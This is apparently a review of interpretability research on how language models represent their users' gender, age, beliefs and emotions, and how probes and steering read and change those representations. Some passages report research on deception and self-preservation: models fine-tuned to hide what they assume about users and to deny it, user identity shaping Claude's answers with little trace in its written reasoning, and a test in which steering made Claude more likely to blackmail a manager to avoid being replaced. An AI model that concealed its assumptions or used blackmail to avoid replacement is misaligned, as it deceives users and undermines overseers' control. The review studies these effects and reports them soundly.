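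Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. Llama 3.1 8B read 32 tokens, the encoder compressed its activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens. They then trained only the decoder on SynthSys, leaving out gender and age. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the system answered questions about gender and age about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder, even though LatentQA reads the complete activations.

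This lets a person inspect the concepts behind an answer. In one example, the system prompt identified the user as a woman, and the user asked about brain fog. The active concepts included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". For a male user, the relevant concepts were the names Jeff and Luis. These names plausibly reflect the user's gender, but someone who saw only "Luis" in the list might not make the connection.

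Huang and colleagues also compared decoders with asking the model directly, in a case where the right answer was known. Llama could not work out the 9,950th prime number, so they supplied it in the user's message as a "top-secret shortcut". Llama's own account was unreliable. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, but they were reading activations from the message that contained the hint, so they may have detected its presence rather than its use.

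### Models that don't report what they assume

Researchers have also trained models to conceal what they assume about the user. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer every user as though they had the same gender, whatever the user's actual gender, and to deny knowing it when asked. They used ordinary chat for 90% of the training data so that the secret would not leave an unnaturally obvious trace.

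Karvonen and colleagues tested their decoder, an "activation oracle" trained on the ordinary Gemma model, on these versions. They recorded activations while the model responded to attempts to extract the secret, then asked the decoder one question about the user's gender. It outperformed all earlier methods that use activations. But a decoder trained on a narrower set of questions got 91% with one learning rate (the size of the training steps) and only 65% with another, where chance is 50%. The full version was less sensitive to such settings. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their decoders often guess wrongly and give an answer even when their confidence is low.

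Which method works best also depends on the prompt used to collect the activations. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), the activation oracle did best when the prompts asked directly about the user. On general questions whose answers depended on gender, an agent that looks up similar activations in a stored collection did best. A direct question about gender may bring gender into the activations, which would make it easier to read than in normal use.

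People without access to activations can sometimes extract information that a model denies having. Cywiński and colleagues' best method of this kind gave the model the start of a user message, such as "The secret is", and had it finish the message. Karvonen and colleagues' decoder matched or beat this method on only two of the three kinds of secret they tested.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. Evidence on newer closed models comes from their behaviour. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a user's name, email address and occupation, then set tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference. In one task, the model chose an action in an ethical dilemma and estimated the chance that it would follow through. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates averaged 1.4 percentage points lower when the user was a well-known AI figure than when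 the user was an ordinary person, and 5.0 points lower when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character.

Models other than Claude showed the difference too. Of 24 models from six families, 22 gave lower estimates for Askell than for ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Earlier models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

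Zhong and colleagues told the models who the user was, so their experiment doesn't test whether models can infer it. A model that doesn't mention the user in its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous people. An auditor who reads only the reasoning could miss an influence that the model would have acknowledged if asked.

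Follow-up questions can expose information an agent has stored about its user, as well as its assumptions. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents UMPeek, which uses an agent's choices to infer what it has stored. When a choice has several possible explanations, the method uses further questions to decide between them. It needs no access to the activations or the stored records, and it still worked against the defences in the study. Making the agent's choices depend less on the stored information can weaken the method, but it can also remove personalization that the user wants.

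## Whether the model uses what can be read

A model may carry an accurate estimate of a user's age through every layer without the reply depending on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes some of the information in activations as left over from earlier processing. Later computation never accesses it, but a probe can still read it.

The toy model from the first section shows how this can happen. One step of steering there moved h from (2, −1) to about (1.06, −1.35), and the probe's reading fell from 0.69 to 0.49. Suppose the later layers use h only through one sum, −0.3 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. That sum is −1.4 both before and after the step, so the step can't change the reply.

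### Information that plays no part in the answer

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers change the activations and watch the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the activations and measured how much the model's performance on its main task fell. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this drop did not necessarily match how well a probe could read the property.

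Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true, rather than anything about the user. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Gemma 2 9B into features, then ranked the features once by how heavily the probe weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features from both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and up to 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, although it changed the probe's output much more. Removing random features flipped 1%.

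The 27% is a best case. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%. The shared features still flipped more, but the gap was much smaller.

A model can also use information that probes read poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A poor probe score is therefore not good evidence that a model ignores the information. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from these vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

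When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMa2Chat for the user's gender, it declined in 88% of conversations. For one of these, they converted the activations at each layer into the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The middle layers gave the correct gender, and the last two layers replaced it with the start of a refusal, so in this case the model had the information but left it out of the reply. The same information could still affect its advice on other subjects, which their steering test examined.

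### Steering ordinary advice

For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with its activations steered towards opposite values of the attribute. They then gave GPT-4 both replies in random order and asked it to choose the one "more targeted" to, for example, a female user. The test counted as a success if GPT-4 chose the reply steered towards that value, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

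The researchers steered the model with both the reading probe, fitted to the appended sentence about the user, and the control probe, fitted to the end of the user's own message.

| Attribute | Replies compared | Reading probe: accuracy | Control probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older adult, adolescent | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
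| Gender | Female, male | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | College, some schooling | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | High, low | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Even the lowest success rate, 24 questions out of 30, is well above chance. However, the researchers picked questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, and some nearly state it, such as a request for tips on "staying independent as I age". The results show that these directions can change advice where the attribute is relevant, but not how often the model's own estimate of the user changes an ordinary reply.

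Using GPT-4 as the judge also limits what the scores can show. It had to pick one reply however small the difference, and it could recognize a reply as meant for a woman only if the reply matched its own assumptions about what women want. Asked what to wear for a first date, the model suggested a sundress when steered towards "female" and jeans when steered towards "male". This shows that the direction affects the reply, but a high score could mean that the model's replies have become more stereotyped rather than more useful to women.

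The education results show the problem most clearly. When steered towards "some schooling", the model explained supply and demand with toys, sad kids and many emoji. The category covered elementary and middle school, so many of its role-played users were probably children. An adult who left school early would fall into the same category and get the same explanation, which GPT-4 could rate as a success.

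Some of the changes are clear without a judge to rate them. When a user in Los Angeles asked how best to get to Hawaii, the model suggested direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered it towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. This was false and would have hidden an option from the user, whereas recommending a cheaper connection might be reasonable personalization. As they steered the model harder towards high status, it recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

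### Why the less accurate probe steers better

Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probe steers better because they fitted it at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer a request, and the requests in the training conversations were varied. They fitted the reading probe at the end of "I think the gender of this user is", where the model is about to name a gender. Part of the reading probe's direction may help the model produce the word "female" without affecting which outfit it recommends. They also started steering at the end of the user's message, the same position where they had fitted the control probe.

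An accurate probe can be a poor guide to steering for a more general reason. Suppose the first number in h is an age signal plus a topic signal, and the second number is the topic signal alone. The most accurate probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves only age. But a real difference in age between users changes only the first number. To raise the reading by 1 along the probe's direction, steering adds 0.5 to the first number and subtracts 0.5 from the second. This produces the intended age reading but also changes the topic signal.

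This could affect either kind of probe, since both are classifiers, but Chen and colleagues found signs that it was worse for the reading probe. They plotted activations from layer 26 and moved those of younger users towards "older adult". Moving them along the reading probe's direction took them outside the range of natural activations, while moving them a suitable distance along the control probe's direction kept them inside it. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the plot covers only one age group at one layer.

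The replies also differed in quality. When steered towards high status with the reading probe, the model recommended luxury cars but kept its usual greeting. With the control probe, it recommended luxury cars and changed its greeting to "Good day to you, sir/madam!"

### Belief Self-Distillation

If reading and steering work best with different directions, one option is to train a representation for both. Holmov and colleagues do this with Belief Self-Distillation, published in September 2026. The method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and training doesn't change the weights of either.

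The teacher reads a conversation. The student never sees it and receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, for instance about their income. The software takes the teacher's activations h at the last token, which are 4,096 numbers, and compresses them into a vector v of 128 numbers:

v = A·h

It then expands v and adds it to the student's activations at the same layer:

new student activations = student activations + B·v

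Training adjusts only the tables of numbers A and B. The target is the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options after reading both the conversation and the question. The loss is the KL divergence between these probabilities and the student's, which is zero when they match. The 128 numbers are the student's only source of information about the conversation, so anything it gets right about the user must have come through them.

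Holmov and colleagues steered gender by averaging v over conversations in which the model took the user to be a man, doing the same for women, and adding the difference through B. A flip is a change in the model's multiple-choice answer about the user. They tested 86 pairs of values across 13 attributes, with 50 conversations for each pair.

| Model | Flips when steering through v | Flips with ordinary steering of h | Flips with random vectors |
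|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compression alone doesn't explain the advantage. With v unchanged, the trained B did better than a random table of the same kind on 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, though on only 62 in Qwen3. But the comparison with ordinary steering is somewhat uneven, because B was trained to change exactly these multiple-choice answers and ordinary steering was not. The 78% is strong evidence that v controls what Llama answers about its user, but weaker evidence about what Llama relies on when it plans a trip or explains a tax form.

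They show only a few examples for ordinary replies, including a changed main character in a story and a different film recommendation. They also found that the intentions a model attributes to its user can affect whether it refuses a request. Choi and colleagues' decoder that reads every layer could also change what a model wrote about its user, and Holmov and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues in which editing activations changed personalization.

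### Effects on other attributes

Steering one attribute in Llama also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. Ordinary steering changed its target attribute only 21% of the time. Holmov and colleagues don't give an off-target rate for random vectors, so some of the 37% may come from the steering vector's size rather than its direction.

Some attributes are hard to separate. The directions for four of the 13, including trust in AI and tolerance of its mistakes, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. Moving the model's representation of a user along one of them therefore moves it along all four. Other side effects may reflect the model's own assumptions, for example that a rich user probably went to university.

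These side effects make it harder to tell what the model used. If its advice changes after a researcher steers income, the cause could be income, education or something else that changed at the same time. Chen and colleagues treated the attributes as independent, which they list as a limitation, and didn't measure side effects on other attributes. The toys and emoji suggest that steering with their education direction also changed the model's representation of the user's age.

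### Stated attributes, inferred attributes and the default user

Many experiments give the model an explicit cue, on the assumption that it works like an inference from conversation. Holmov and colleagues tested this with probes trained on messages that began with a statement such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 (macro F1) on other messages of this kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is 0.34.

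The first score is weak evidence because each value of an attribute had only four fixed phrasings, and the test messages reused them with different tasks. A probe could score just as well by recognizing the sentences. The two tests also used different labels. The label for an explicit message was the attribute it stated, while the label for a natural conversation was the model's own multiple-choice answer. Even so, a score close to chance is a serious problem for using such a probe on real chats. Probes trained on the natural conversations generalized better, scoring about 0.7 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on explicit messages.

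The vectors for different users were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their mean. Holmov and colleagues treat this mean as the model's default user and estimate that only 20% of the representation is specific to the individual. In all three models, the default user is a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions, though the probes' confidence was high only for the good intentions.

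They think the default partly reflects the conversations they used. It also seems to depend on the questions. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the three models, yet Choi and colleagues found that it assumed its users were American and its stories about them almost always had a female main character.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A steered model may do things the unsteered model never would. In Llama, Holmov and colleagues tried vectors up to 1.9 times as long as the average activation at the steered layer. They rejected any strength at which the model no longer gave a usable answer on more than 15% of the test items. This rules out strengths that stop the model from working, but a model can still give a usable answer while its activations are in a state that no conversation would produce.

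*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common ways of editing a model produce such unnatural activations. A simple case shows why they are hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both points are natural, but the result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the origin, outside the circle.

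This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But Grant and colleagues also built small networks in which the unnatural activations switched on a pathway that stays inactive on normal inputs, and that pathway produced the output the researcher had predicted. The experiment would then seem to confirm that the model uses an attribute when it doesn't. The false answer about flights to Hawaii could have arisen this way, and we can't rule that out from the reply alone.

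As a check, random vectors of the same length flipped 13% of Llama's answers, so most of the 78% depends on the particular direction. In Qwen3 they flipped 27%, over half of what steering through v achieved, so that result needs more caution. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared interventions at two neighbouring tokens. They disturbed the activations about equally but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, which general disruption wouldn't explain. Researchers can also try to keep the activations natural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along a path that stays within the region natural activations occupy, instead of the usual straight line.

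### Changing who the user is

Changing the text avoids the problem, because the model computes its own activations from the new text. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks with 280 different users: 70 famous people in AI, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary people. With famous AI figures, Claude was less confident in its own choices, estimated its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 percentage points lower, and graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so recognizing the person seems to have an effect beyond that of recognizing the employer.

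These averages are small, but some names produce larger differences. On requests that might be harmful, Claude was suspicious of Amanda Askell 7.3 percentage points less often than of ordinary users. It was suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing language models, 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues stress that the differences reflect how the model reacts to a name, not anything about the person. The names with the largest effects also vary by model. In GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name produced the largest overall shift, and Askell's ranked 45th.

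The user's identity appeared in Claude's reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning, so the true figure may be higher. The drop in confidence also occurred when they switched reasoning off, so it doesn't seem to depend on the model reasoning about the user in words.

In other cases, the user's identity made no detectable difference. Claude's rate of outright refusal was about the same for famous AI figures as for ordinary users. Small trials on more objective tasks, such as judging whether a model had cheated its scoring system, also found no effect, although Claude's scores on some of them were already nearly perfect and had little room to change. A name in the system prompt also made almost no difference in Weeber and colleagues' tests, although probes can read gender from first names.

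How much freedom a task leaves the model may matter as much as what the model knows about the user. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude a detailed scoring guide for the grading task, the gap between famous and ordinary users disappeared with three of the four guides but remained with the longest.

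## The user's beliefs, knowledge and emotions

A user's age and education stay the same throughout a conversation, but their beliefs, knowledge and mood can change from one message to the next. Someone may be sure that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then change their mind after reading the reply. To reply well when a user believes something false and the model has the right answer, the model has to distinguish what is true from what the user thinks is true.

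Much of the research on how language models track beliefs uses short stories about fictional characters, adapted from tests that psychologists give to children. The results may not apply to users, because models may track a user's beliefs differently from a character's.

### Telling a character's belief from the truth

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The statement "the pitcher contains oat milk" is false in both versions, but Noor believes it when she hasn't seen the swap.

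Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral 7B stories like this, each followed by a statement about what had happened. They recorded the activations of every attention head (the units that make up the attention part of a layer) at the last token. They then trained one set of probes on these activations to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether the character believed it.

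Linear probes on many attention heads could predict whether a statement was true. On most heads they predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but on a group in the middle layers they exceeded 80%. Whether Noor believes a statement depends on both whether it is true and whether she saw the swap. She believes the true statement if she saw it and the false one if she didn't. A linear probe that could only add up those two facts separately would get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, so the best heads seem to represent the combination itself.

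Mistral had the information but didn't use it well. When Zhu and colleagues asked what the character believed, Mistral answered correctly in 95% of the stories where the character saw the change, but in only 33% of those where the character missed it. They then steered the most informative heads towards "the character believes this, and it is false". This raised accuracy on the missed changes to 66%, and the share of stories in which Mistral got both versions right from 31% to 58%. Steering in random directions made almost no difference.

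The same method helped DeepSeek 7B less. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change but fell from 73% to 63% when the character saw it, and the share of cases where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken, without making it better at identifying which ones were.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed a wider range of models and found that larger and fine-tuned ones represented beliefs better. However, rewording the prompt could disturb these representations even when the meaning stayed the same. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), rewording affected how models represented the characters' beliefs, while their representation of the truth was fairly stable. If the same holds for users, a probe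 for a user's beliefs will be more sensitive to phrasing than a probe for what is true.

### Looking up a belief when a question needs it

Probes can show where a belief is readable, but not how the model gets it there. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama 3 70B, with further tests on two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model goes through roughly these steps:

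1. While processing the story, it marks each character, object and drink with its position in the order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. It copies the positions of the character and the object to the token for the drink. The vector for "coffee" now also records "second character, second object".
3. The names in the question bring "second character, second object" to the last token. Attention finds the drink with the matching record and returns that drink's position, which is "second".
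4. Attention uses "second" to find the drink again, and this time copies the word "coffee" to the last token.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. It works much like a cloakroom, where matching numbers on the coat and ticket let the owner collect the coat later instead of carrying it around.

For their best evidence, they wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the last token's activations from this story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original, which is not the correct answer to either story. At those layers, the last token evidently encoded the position "the first drink", and the model had not yet retrieved the word.

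Another lookback handles what the characters can see. By default, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model gives the sentence about visibility its own marker, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Bob. The model can then answer "beer". Prakash and colleagues are less certain about this part, because two characters aren't enough to work out exactly what the model retrieves.

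Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its mistakes. Still, on this account the model never stores "Carla believes the cup contains coffee" as a complete fact. It keeps the pieces where they occur in the text and combines them when a question requires it. This makes sense for a program that processes text in order, without access to the questions that come later.

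The choice of token therefore matters a great deal when reading a user's beliefs. A probe at the end of an unrelated message could miss a belief that the model could retrieve as soon as it became relevant. Changing the activations at a single token could also fail, since the model can attend to the original words again at later tokens.

### Beliefs that the text states outright

Users often say what they think, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what they saw. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares stated beliefs ("Anna believes the cup is blue") with beliefs that the model has to infer from who Anna saw painting the cup. It uses open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

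Models represent the colour in much the same place whether the belief is stated or inferred. Steele and colleagues found one small set of directions that controlled the answer for stated beliefs and another for inferred beliefs. In models without chat training, each set also controlled the answer for the other kind of belief, with 74–97% of its usual effect. The models arrived at the colour differently for each kind, since changing which painter Anna saw flipped the inferred belief in 99% of cases but hardly ever changed a stated one.

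They then told the models that Anna believes the cup is blue, but that it is really red. The directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about the cup's real colour. A different component, at the end of the question, selects whether to answer with the belief or the fact. Copying this component from a question about somebody's belief into a question that would otherwise get "red" changed the answer to "blue" every time, even though the first question was about a different object and colour. Removing it from OLMo 2 7B cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

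A probe would have been misleading here. In one of the models, a probe on the colour words perfectly classified each as coming from the belief or the fact, but the same directions controlled the colour in the answer in both cases.

Steele and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini's replies to test how it tracks a character's belief as a story goes on. After stating Anna's belief about a cup's colour, they added that someone had repainted the cup. The model switched to the new colour in 91% of cases when Anna saw the repainting, and kept the old one in 84% when she didn't. When they restated her original belief after she had seen the repainting, the model went back to it every time. A chat model needs the same ability when a user reads a correction, whether the user accepts it or still disagrees.

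### Tracking what a user believes

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025), a small study published as a blog post, used conversations instead of stories. Kamdar had GPT-5 mini play users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure about one of 121 claims, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The user's first message implied the belief, the next few turns were about something else, and then the user returned to the topic with a neutral question. Kamdar trained probes on Qwen3 8B's activations and tested them on claims that weren't in the training data.

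| Where the probe read | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of the opening message | 93% | 86% |
| End of the last message | 82% | 58% |

Guessing would give about 33%. The probe in the second row recovers more than half of what Garg calls the headroom, since (0.82 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.57. But 58% is probably too low a baseline, because the longer conversation still includes the opening message, and word counts from that message alone reach 86%. The probe's 82% shows that the information was available at the last token several turns later, but not that Qwen inferred anything beyond what the opening words revealed.

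Kamdar then tested how the user's belief reached the last token by blocking attention from that token to the opening message and retraining the probes. Accuracy on the belief fell to 38–40%, while a separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. The messages in between evidently carried little readable information about the belief, so it had to come from the opening message, as Prakash and colleagues' account predicts. Kamdar points out that the block removes many routes at once and can't rule out a standing representation in some other form.

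Kamdar tried to steer the model by adding the difference between its activations for "the user believes this" and "the user disbelieves this" at the last token of the user's message, but this didn't reliably change the length or tone of the reply. The directions for different claims were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, so there may be no general direction for "the user believes this" in a model of this size. Copying activations between conversations didn't work reliably either, and Kamdar suspects a bug.

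This failure is only weak evidence that the model does not use the user's belief. The edit did not change the opening message, so the model could still get the belief from it when generating the reply. Zhu and colleagues, who did change their models' answers, steered many attention heads at every generated token. They also measured answers to a question about the belief itself, whereas the length and tone of a reply might not depend on the belief.

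### Knowledge, expertise and sycophancy

A person can also have no belief on a subject. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, "unknown" is the right answer for a character who had no way of finding out, so the model has to track what characters don't know as well as what they wrongly believe. Larger models seem better at this. Steele and colleagues cite a study of 41 open models by Trott and colleagues, in which sensitivity to what a character could know increased with model size.

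Stories usually state what a character saw, but a user's knowledge more often has to be inferred from their vocabulary or the questions they ask. For example, someone who asks what an interest rate is probably doesn't know how a mortgage works. Expertise is also specific to a subject. A law professor may know nothing about plumbing, so a probe for education, like the one in TalkTuner, is a poor substitute for a probe for expertise.

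Garg's objection would apply strongly to an expertise probe, because experts use technical terms. A harder test would include experts who write plainly and beginners who have copied jargon.

A model's representation of a user's beliefs could matter for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes answers less accurate. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall is visible from space and asks which other structures are. A model that replies with a list might lack the correct information, or it might have it and still answer as if the user were right. These two failures need different remedies, but the reply alone doesn't show which one occurred.

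Steele and colleagues' results suggest that the second failure could happen because the model has both answers available but selects the belief when the question called for the fact. This is a hypothesis. Their prompts stated the true colour, whereas when a user has a misconception, the model must recall the truth from its weights. Researchers could test the hypothesis by removing the component that selects beliefs and checking whether the model agrees with fewer false claims.

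*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models that correctly predict somebody's mental state don't always behave in line with that prediction. For example, a model could state exactly what a user doesn't know and still write an explanation that assumes they know it. Other attributes may matter here too, such as how much the user trusts AI, one of the 13 that Holmov and colleagues extracted.

### Whose emotion a reading describes

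A user writes that they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The user is cheerful, the situation is dangerous, and a good reply would sound concerned. If a readout returns a single emotion for this exchange, it could reflect the user's mood, the danger of the situation, or the appropriate tone for the reply.

Earlier work mainly studied whether models infer emotions at all. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found that emotion inference is concentrated in specific layers, across model families and sizes. They also probed for appraisals, the judgements about an event that many psychologists think give rise to emotions, such as whether someone is to blame for it.

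In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic went on to ask whose emotion the activations represent. They studied Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions to get one direction per emotion.

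One test used a cheerful message from a user about a dose of Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg increased the "terrified" reading in the later layers, even on the user's own words. The reading was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood. A company that used it to find frightened users would flag someone who feels fine, though the danger might still justify the flag.

The emotion reading also changes between the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as one from a user who says that AI makes them nervous. Readings at the last token before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the end of the user's message, but they predicted the emotion of the reply with a correlation of 0.87. Many studies of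 user attributes record activations near that token, so a researcher looking for the user's emotion could measure the assistant's instead.

Sofroniew and colleagues separated the speakers' emotions using dialogues in which a language model gave the human and the assistant randomly chosen emotions. They found two sets of directions, one for the emotions of whoever is speaking and one for those of the other person. The two directions for each emotion are nearly at right angles.

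| Where the researcher reads | "Current speaker" direction | "Other speaker" direction |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | User's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
| Assistant's reply | Assistant's emotion | User's emotion |

Neither set of directions is specific to the user. When the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two people with generic names, they got almost the same directions. A readout of the user's emotion therefore has to switch between the two sets with each turn. Even then, the "other speaker" directions seem to partly represent how the current speaker might react, so a reading from the assistant's reply could mix the user's sadness with the assistant's sympathy.

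### Emotions that come and go

Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that tracks a person's mood throughout a conversation. They tried to find one by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 7%. Its accuracy was 76% for hidden emotions and 39% when the character was discussing a neutral topic.

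The classifier scored well on the test dialogues, but when the researchers ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little to do with emotion. It had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues, which the test dialogues shared because they came from the same source. The same problem affects probes for age and gender.

The model may look up emotions the way it looks up beliefs. In another test, a message described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At the second mention, even if it was just "her", the representation of that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers while the other person's stayed weak. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting record of a mood is either encoded nonlinearly or stored in the keys and values that attention uses.

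Some context does carry over without such a reminder. One comparison used two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed only in whether the marriage had been going well or badly. In the later layers, the difference in the "happy" reading persisted through the identical description of the party and was large again just before the reply. So if a user mentions a bereavement and then asks for a spreadsheet formula, the reading for grief might be faint during the second request, but that wouldn't mean that the model had lost the information or that the user felt better.

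The emotion directions also affect what Claude does. In one test, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Steering towards "desperate" made an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 substantially more likely to blackmail him, and steering towards "calm" made it less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on sycophancy. These experiments changed the assistant's emotion, so they don't measure how much a user's emotion shapes the reply.

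A user's state can indirectly affect emotion readings from the assistant. In a transcript from an automated audit, the user sent garbled technical requests, and the "afraid" reading rose as Claude considered whether the person might be confused or unwell. A monitor could treat this rise as a sign that the user is vulnerable, but it would be detecting Claude's assessment of the user, not the user's own fear.

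*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions how closely Claude's representations resemble human emotion, partly because human emotions don't have uniform neural signatures. A more immediate problem for reading users' emotions is that the directions come from stories a model wrote to portray emotions it was assigned. People in distress may write differently, and some try to hide their distress.

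### From characters to users

| Work | Whose state | Who wrote the text | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Prakash, Steele and their colleagues | Story characters | Researchers or software, from templates | The facts of the story |
| Kamdar | Simulated users | GPT-5 mini | The belief GPT-5 mini was told to convey |
| Sofroniew and colleagues (directions) | Story characters and simulated speakers | Language models | The emotion in the writing instructions |
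| Holmov and colleagues | Partly real users | People, plus a set of adversarial prompts | The model's own answers about the user |

No study in this table pairs real users' messages with those users' own reports of what they believed or felt. Holmov and colleagues' text comes closest, since they use about 27,000 real conversations, but their labels record the model's inferences about the user. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched real chatbot conversations for passages that strongly activated their directions. This search can confirm that strong readings tend to fall on emotional text, but it can't measure how many upset users the readings miss.

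The story results show what models can do, and there is some reason to think models use the same mechanisms for users. Claude's emotion directions were almost identical for the human in a chat and for a person with a generic name. Kamdar's blocking experiment is also consistent with the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in stories.

Stories and conversations with users still differ in ways that could matter. A story about Noor includes whether she saw the swap, and the question that follows is about her belief. Users rarely describe what they have and haven't seen, and they ask about the milk itself rather than their beliefs about it. A model can often answer them without working out what they believe, so evidence that it can track a belief on request doesn't show that it does so in ordinary use.

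A direct test would ask people what they believe about a subject, or how upset they are, before they start chatting, and compare their answers with a readout from the model's internals during the conversation. Ratings by outside readers would be a weaker standard, because those readers are also guessing from the messages. A service could use the readout to respond to someone in distress, and a company could use it to find vulnerable people to exploit, so it matters how often the readout is wrong and which people it is wrong about.

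Accuracy would probably drop on natural conversations, as it did when Holmov and colleagues tested probes for stated attributes. The drop might be smaller for emotions, since people who are upset often say so, but in those cases a classifier that read only the text would also do well.

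## Dashboards that show users what the model infers about them and let them correct it

A chat product that can read a user's attributes from activations could also show them to that user. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed a dashboard next to the chat window. One part would show what the model represents about the user, and another would show what it represents about itself, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction. They called the essay speculative and had not tested the idea on anyone.

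### Instruments in other machines

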